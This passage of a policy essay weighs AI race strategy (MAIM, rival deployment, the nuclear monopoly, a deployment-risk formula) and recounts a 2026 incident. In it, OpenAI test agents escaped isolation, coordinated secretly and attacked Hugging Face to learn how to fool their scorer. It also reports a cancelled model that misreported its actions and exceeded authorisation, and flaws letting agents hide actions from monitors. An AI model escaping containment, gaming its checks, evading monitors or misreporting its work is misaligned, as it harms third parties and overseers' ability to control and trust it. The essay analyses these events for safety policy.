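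Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would attack to prevent any country from gaining a lead big enough to stop them all, so no country could safely get very far ahead. MAIM might still give some protection against catastrophe by slowing the race at the top, but that protection would come from mutual threats and wouldn't require a cautious leader.

There are several strong objections.

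*It is hard to see what a rival is doing.* A country can count missile silos from space, but it can't photograph a better training algorithm, and a data centre looks much the same whether it is serving chatbots or training something dangerous. If a rival has an 80% chance of noticing a secret dash for superintelligence, and sabotage then works half the time, there is still a 60% chance that the dash isn't stopped.

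*There is no obvious line to defend.* It is clear whether a nuclear explosion has happened, but AI improves with every release, so each side has to guess which improvement crosses the line. If the line is vague, a nervous government may attack a project that was never dangerous, and a bold one may keep advancing in small steps.

*Sabotage usually only delays a rival.* The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them. Fifteen years later, the United States and Israel were bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Unlike a centrifuge, an AI model can also be copied and stored in several places.

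*It could start a war.* Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power, and a country that feared such an attack might strike first.

The third objection is weaker for AI than it looks. Most measured leads are well under a year, so an attack that set the leader back by six months could let the follower catch up. The leader knows this, and might decide that racing isn't worth it. But a leader that sabotaged a follower would gain only six months each time. It would have to keep attacking as the follower became better protected after each attack, and do the same to every new follower.

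A defender of MAIM can also say that deterrence doesn't need certainty. A government might hold back if it saw even a 40% chance of losing a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Holding back seems reasonable when the government expects to win by waiting, but much less so when it thinks its rival is about to finish first. MAIM also does nothing about a small developer who needs only a few chips and has no cities to threaten, so the proposal has to include controls on chips.

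### The rival AI deployment problem

Karnofsky's deployment problem is what a leader should do with its own system. A state on the other side faces what some people call the *rival AI deployment problem*. It has convincing evidence that a rival is more than 75% likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears the result. It can accept the deployment, negotiate an agreement before it happens, or threaten coercion.

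*Acceptance* avoids a war, but it leaves the rival to decide alone how carefully to test its system and what to use it for. Great powers seldom accept such a threat, but the Soviet Union accepted its own dissolution without a major war, and Britain gave up its leading position to the United States.

*Coercion* has one advantage, which is that a state can start it without anybody's consent. The state could begin with sanctions, such as cutting the rival off from chips, cloud computing or banks, then move on to covert sabotage and then military strikes. Each step is likely to only delay a determined rival, and when a step fails, the state comes under pressure to take the next. Rich and powerful states, which are the most likely to be building advanced AI, are also the hardest to hurt with sanctions.

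*An agreement before deployment* would probably need two parts. The first is that nobody deploys a system without good evidence that it is aligned, which almost everyone has reason to want. The second, which is harder and gets less attention, is that the states agree on what the AI will be for. Medical research and clean energy would be easy to accept, but research in basic physics might lead to new weapons, and a system that protected the world from other catastrophes might need to monitor everyone. Even a state that fully trusted its rival's engineers to align their AI could refuse to let it reorganise the world.

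The promise is hard to make believable. States might monitor one another's data centres, or build in a physical lock that blocks large training runs until both sides give permission. These methods are unproven, and an agreement could easily take longer than two years. Still, an agreement looks like the least bad of the three options. A state can turn to threats if an agreement fails, but it will find an agreement much harder to reach if it begins with sabotage.

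In practice the options overlap. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal followed years of sanctions, so threats can get a government to negotiate. But a state that signs under threat has a strong incentive to look for a way out of the agreement.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a chance to try all of this after the Second World War. From July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, to August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one, it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its lead lasted just over four years, several times as long as any measured in AI.

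The United States tried an agreement first. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority could carry out inspections, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own project while the Americans still had the bomb. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. That December the UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet agreement.

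Some Americans wanted to use force. Early in 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The historian Marc Trachtenberg shows in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that officials and officers took such ideas more seriously, and for longer, than people later remembered. But no president adopted them. In 1950, the policy paper NSC-68 rejected a preventive attack because many Americans would find it repugnant and it probably wouldn't force the Soviet Union to surrender.

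The second reason is that the American nuclear monopoly wasn't enough to win a war quickly. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by itself bring about a surrender.

The American nuclear monopoly wasn't much use for bargaining either. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin although he still didn't have one. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argues that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because Stalin was afraid of looking weak. Anyone who expects a lead in AI to make Beijing more cooperative has to explain why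 China's leaders would react differently.

The Americans also didn't know how long their lead would last. In July 1949, their intelligence agencies judged that mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested their first bomb the following month. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had helped them catch up sooner.

This history supports most of what critics of protective leads claim. The leader couldn't use its advantage to secure a lasting agreement, wouldn't use it to start a war, and lost it sooner than it expected. Someone who believes in pivotal acts can instead conclude that the peaceful approach failed, and that by the time this was obvious, the chance to use force without heavy losses had passed. If nuclear weapons had been certain to destroy the world once a second country had them, Groves would have been right about using force.

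The best evidence against using a lead to stop rivals is that the United States didn't stop the Soviet Union from getting nuclear weapons, and the two countries settled into deterrence and later signed arms control treaties. Even now, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A preventive war in 1946 would have killed a great many people to prevent a nuclear war that hasn't happened. But only survivors can look back on the nuclear age, so they may underestimate how dangerous it was. Survival depended partly on luck in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and nobody knows whether the chance of getting through the Cold War was 95% or 50%.

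AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways. Deterrence can't prevent an accidental loss of control over an AI. A stolen model can also run on any suitable computers, whereas plutonium is hard to make and can't be copied. Both differences make it more dangerous to let followers catch up than it was in 1949. An advanced AI might also give its owner a much more decisive advantage than nine bombs did. It might let the owner disable a rival's computers without killing anybody, which a president who refused to bomb Moscow might agree to.

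A president who used AI to break into China's data centres would also have to trust it not to do anything else while it was there. Truman did not have this problem, because an atomic bomb could not choose its own target.

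## The pressure to deploy unverified systems

The peaceful uses of a lead have to work before the followers catch up, and they may not. Suppose a cautious leader has shared its safety methods, patched what it could and asked governments to act, but a careless follower is still only months away from a dangerous system. The leader has a more capable, undeployed system that might be able to build better defences or shut the follower down, but nobody yet has good evidence that this system will do what its developers intend.

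Critics of protective leads argue that the strategy gives the leader a reason to deploy an unverified system. A company that cared only about profit would lose some sales by spending another six months on tests. A company that got ahead to prevent a catastrophe, and believes a rival is about to cause one, may think everyone could die because of that delay. The less it trusts its rivals, the more risk it will accept from its own system, so the people most worried about AI could release the system that causes the catastrophe.

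In the comments on *The Checklist*, RobertM described a situation in which a careful developer has to reach superhuman AI first because the others are less careful. Governments could reason the same way. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

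Karnofsky, who uses Magma to think through this choice, doesn't rule out deploying. In 2022, he imagined Magma working with an international AI agency and concluding that dangerous systems had to be suppressed worldwide and that milder measures couldn't do it. He thought it imaginable that the two should then advocate "taking a real risk of deploying catastrophically misaligned AI" rather than stand by while others deployed theirs. He called this "a true last resort" and wanted a high bar for the decision, because any actor may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it goes first.

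So Karnofsky, a careful defender of the strategy, has accepted in principle what the critics describe. But he put it at the end of a long list of other measures, and he assumed for the sake of argument that Magma and the agency both meant well and would in fact act well. A real company would have to decide without that assurance, and possibly without the agency.

### When deploying looks better than waiting

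Karnofsky doesn't give a formula, but a simple one follows from his two kinds of risk. Let

- q be the chance that the leader's own system causes a catastrophe if the leader deploys it;
- r be the chance that a rival's system causes one if the leader waits;
- s be the share of r that deployment removes.

If the leader waits, humanity survives with probability 1 − r. If the leader deploys, humanity has to survive the leader's system and then the rivals' remaining risk, which is (1 − s)·r. Assuming the two risks are independent, deploying gives the better chance of survival when

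(1 − q)(1 − (1 − s)·r) > 1 − r

which rearranges to

q < s·r / (1 − (1 − s)·r)

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Risk from rivals (r) | Share that deployment removes (s) | Highest risk worth taking with one's own system (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 40% | 10% | 6% |

The 25% in the top row is worrying because it matches Greenblatt's guess for a developer making only a token effort at safety. A leader afraid enough of its rivals could therefore use this reasoning to justify deploying a system on which it had done hardly any safety work.

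The limit on q is never higher than r. Even if deployment removed all the danger from rivals, the leader would still need its own system to be less dangerous than theirs combined. A cautious company with many careless rivals may easily believe that its system meets this condition.

The formula also allows more risk for drastic uses. If r is 40% and the leader's system would improve defences only a little (s is 10%), the leader should accept at most a 6% risk. If the same system could shut down nearly every rival (s is 90%), the limit rises to 37.5%. But q would probably rise too, since stopping rivals by force may take a much more capable system, as Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts implies.

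### How the leader could get it wrong

Suppose the leader estimates that q is 10%, r is 40% and s is 50%. It expects deployment to cut the total risk of catastrophe from 40% to 28%, so it deploys. The table shows what happens if one of those estimates is wrong.

| | Total risk if the leader waits | Total risk if it deploys |
|---|---|---|
| All three estimates are right | 40% | 28% |
| Rivals' risk is really 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
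| Deployment really removes only 10% of rivals' risk | 40% | 42% |
| The leader's own system really has a 30% risk | 40% | 44% |

Any one of these mistakes can turn a good decision into a bad one, and all three are easy to make. The leader may overestimate r because it knows its own precautions in detail but can't see most of its rivals'. It may overestimate s if it judges a defensive system by what it can design and forgets how slowly hospitals and power companies install new defenses. And it may underestimate q because a misaligned system could pass the leader's tests.

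Having several careful developers makes this worse, because only one of them has to be too optimistic for a dangerous system to be deployed. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose five developers could each deploy a system whose true risk is above the limit, and each has a 20% chance of underestimating the risk enough to go ahead. If their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them deploys.

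Developers can also create the danger they fear. Suppose there are only two, and each thinks its own system has a 10% risk and the other's has 30%. If each also thinks that deploying would halve the other's risk, the limit on q is about 18%. Both put their own risk below that limit, so both deploy. If each system really has a 20% risk and neither deployment makes the other safer, together they run a 36% risk of catastrophe. They would have avoided that risk if both had waited. The formula treats r as a fact about the rivals, but some of it may come from their fear of the leader.

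### What the formula leaves out

The leader can usually wait for a while and then decide again. Suppose q is 20%, r is 40% and s is 50%. Deploying immediately gives a total risk of 36%, which is better than waiting forever. But suppose three months of further work would cut q to 10%, and the risk of a rival causing a catastrophe in those months is 3%. Working for three months and then deploying lowers the total risk to about 29%. The tests might also show that the system is dangerous, in which case the leader could keep it switched off.

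Rivals who see a powerful new system at work may also hurry to finish their own or try to steal the leader's, as Gwern expects China would. If this adds more danger than it removes, s is negative and no value of q justifies deploying the system.

The formula also leaves out consent. A surgeon normally needs a patient's permission to operate, even when the operation would improve the patient's chances. A company that deploys a system with a 25% chance of killing everyone is taking that risk on behalf of billions of people, most of whom have no say. Approval from an elected government would help, but people in other countries didn't elect it.

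The formula treats the leader's risk and the rivals' risk as independent. If the leader and its rivals all use the same flawed methods, deploying the leader's system adds less danger than the formula implies, which strengthens the case for deployment.

### How a leader could avoid the choice

A defender of protective leads can reply that the leader may not need its most powerful system. Karnofsky suggests that Magma could train deliberately limited ones. It could train a system not to plan many steps ahead, or reward a system when people approve of its plans and rarely or never for the results. Such systems would be less useful but also less dangerous. They could check a stronger system's reasoning for signs of deception, and they might be enough for some defensive work. Some evidence for this comes from cybersecurity, where Anthropic's business customers patched many flaws without the restricted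 Mythos Preview.

A careless follower won't limit itself to verified systems as a careful leader would. If verification takes four months and the followers are four months behind, the leader's best verified system is only about as good as the followers' best unverified one. For defence, the useful lead is the leader's advantage in time minus the time it takes to verify a system. Cutting a month from verification would therefore help as much as adding a month to the lead, without speeding up the race.

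Another reply is that many small improvements could replace one drastic act. Suppose r is 40%, and the leader has ten defensive measures that each remove a tenth of the remaining danger from rivals and each carry a 0.5% risk of their own. Together they reduce the total risk to about 18%. A single act that removed as much of the danger from rivals, but carried a 25% risk of its own, would reduce it only to about 35%. However, the ten measures would probably take longer, and they have to be in place before a careless follower deploys.

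Anything that lowers r also lowers the risk a leader can justify taking. If defences and agreements cut r from 40% to 10%, the limit on q falls from 25% to 5% when s is 50%. The leader therefore has a reason to start working on defences and agreements long before it has to choose whether to deploy. Besides defensive technology, Karnofsky suggests deals between AI companies, including mergers. If rivals owned shares in Magma, for example, they would lose less by letting it go first and have less reason to race.

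He also thinks that if Magma finds in testing that its alignment methods don't work, or wouldn't work for a less careful developer, it should use the evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. This gives a leader with a dangerous system an alternative to deploying it.

These replies work best if AI improves gradually. A sudden jump could leave the leader with verified systems too weak to defend anyone and a strong system it hasn't had time to verify. Karnofsky sees the prospect of such jumps as central to the views of those most confident of failure.

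### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an unverified system did damage before anyone had deployed it. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, began while OpenAI was internally testing several models on ExploitGym, which requires a model to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was for internal research only, and the company ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents (copies of the models working independently) discussed with one another during the attack.

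Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the agents' behavior with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who debated Bowman's plan. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

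The agents already had a way to produce the hidden codes. They believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, but over 90% of those active on the board at its height quickly joined in.

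Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days at the company, focused mostly on one week in July, and didn't verify OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

The attack is good evidence that a developer can badly underestimate q. It isn't an example of what critics of protective leads predict, because nobody ran this test to get ahead of a careless rival. OpenAI had tested the isolated computers that were supposed to contain the agents, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. The company also had software that monitors a model's reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more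 than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had already noticed an agent using a message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand how significant this was. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, the company resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. If those leaders had used the formula on 5 July, they would have entered a value of q that colleagues had reason to think was too low.

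The attack also shows that the formula is wrong to assume the leader's system is harmless while the leader waits. Training and testing a powerful system already carry some action risk. In this case the risk may have been higher than it would have been after release, because OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut its models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

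### What the companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed down several times. The table gives each company's own explanation, drawn from their announcements and press reports.

| What the company held back | Its stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | The Hugging Face attack and signs that its next model, Astra, could be a critical cyber risk | Two weeks |
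| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same, until it had more evidence of alignment and better security | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet in September | 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed internal safety and alignment tests | Cancelled |
| Anthropic: pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) of its next flagship model | It wanted a higher standard of safety and alignment first | At least six weeks, from November |

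OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the August slowdown may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

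OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, the model it had been worried about. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity but that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it began the rollout two days later. OpenAI had built a test based on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would target surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59%.

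These results make it unfair to call GPT-6 Astra unchecked, but the checks were OpenAI's own, and it is harder to say whether they amounted to good evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised in an essay the company published three days after the rollout began to hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary, but he wanted broader intervention. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* also quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

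Safety evidence about one model can quickly go out of date, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far. Within a month, it cancelled the October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model was more deceptive in tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it also wrote better and handled complex jobs well. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. A leader that trusts a new system because the last one did well could be making a serious mistake.

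This cancellation is the best evidence from 2026 against the critics. OpenAI had strong competitors and a more useful product nearly ready, but didn't release it. However, OpenAI probably lost much less by cancelling the release than it would have by abandoning a whole generation of models. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6.

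### Did a lead make the difference?

Feeling comfortably ahead doesn't seem to be why OpenAI slowed down. In August, Sam Altman admitted that on pretraining "we fell behind where we wanted to be", according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026). This counts against the view that only a leader can be careful. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was behind overall, but a company deliberately giving up some of its lead would probably not have described its position that way.

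Incidents explain OpenAI's behaviour much better. Two of its pauses came within days or weeks of security failures, and Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI's findings about its newer models also mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a report that OpenAI was slowing training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Jain's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also came from tests, though OpenAI treats that decision as separate from the September pause.

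Anthropic's delay is the better candidate for an example of a leader using up some of its lead. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it, and UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance. More than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic was also moving sensitive training to isolated computers and had fixed over 18,000 flaws in its own systems. But smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) says the delay will last until at least January, and Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied by then. He estimates that the leading American developers are at most a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up a large part of any lead Anthropic has.

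Both companies had other reasons to look careful. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that Altman spoke ahead of OpenAI's planned stock market listing, and quotes him saying that "people are pretty negative on AI". When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its own listing. The money it raised may have made it easier to wait, although new shareholders could equally have pushed it to hurry. The public record doesn't show how much each of these motives mattered.

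During the acute risk period, a company that becomes careful only after an accident will be too late if its first serious accident is an irreversible catastrophe. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Hugging Face survived it. If capabilities grow gradually, smaller accidents will probably come first, as they did in 2026, but sudden growth may bring no useful warning.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume training. Before it did so on 1 October, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its isolated computers and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit. Three weeks later, METR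 and Redwood published new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### What a closer race might change

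Neither company's explanation for pausing suggests that it was choosing between an unverified system and an imminent catastrophe caused by someone else. Without that choice, we should expect restraint even on the critics' own argument. At the earlier illustrative hazard of 0.1 a year, rivals would add a risk of about 1.1% over six weeks. If deploying removed half of that risk, deploying six weeks early would be worthwhile only if waiting would lower q by less than about 0.6 percentage points. Six weeks of serious safety work on a worrying model should lower q by more than that.

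The calculation changes if the leader thinks a careless rival is about to deploy. If those six weeks carried a 40% risk instead of 1.1%, and deployment again removed half of that risk, a leader could justify deploying a system with a 20% risk even if six more weeks of work would halve the system's risk. The 2026 pauses don't show what OpenAI or Anthropic would do in that situation. Both companies have written policies that let them consider rivals' behaviour when deciding on safeguards or delays, and an executive under that much pressure could interpret such a policy loosely.

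The pauses were also short. OpenAI's lasted about as long as Google's brief spells at the top of Epoch AI's index. A company that can stop for two weeks might not stop for six months while a rival it considers reckless overtakes it. The public knows mainly about pauses that companies chose to announce, and a developer that cut a test short because a competitor was close would have little reason to disclose it.

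A company that takes this danger seriously could limit its own discretion in advance by publishing the highest q it would ever accept, whatever its rivals were doing, and letting outsiders estimate q for each new system. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could provide these estimates, but they cannot stop a deployment. Amodei's proposed regulator could stop one, but a government that feared losing to China might be reluctant to use that power.
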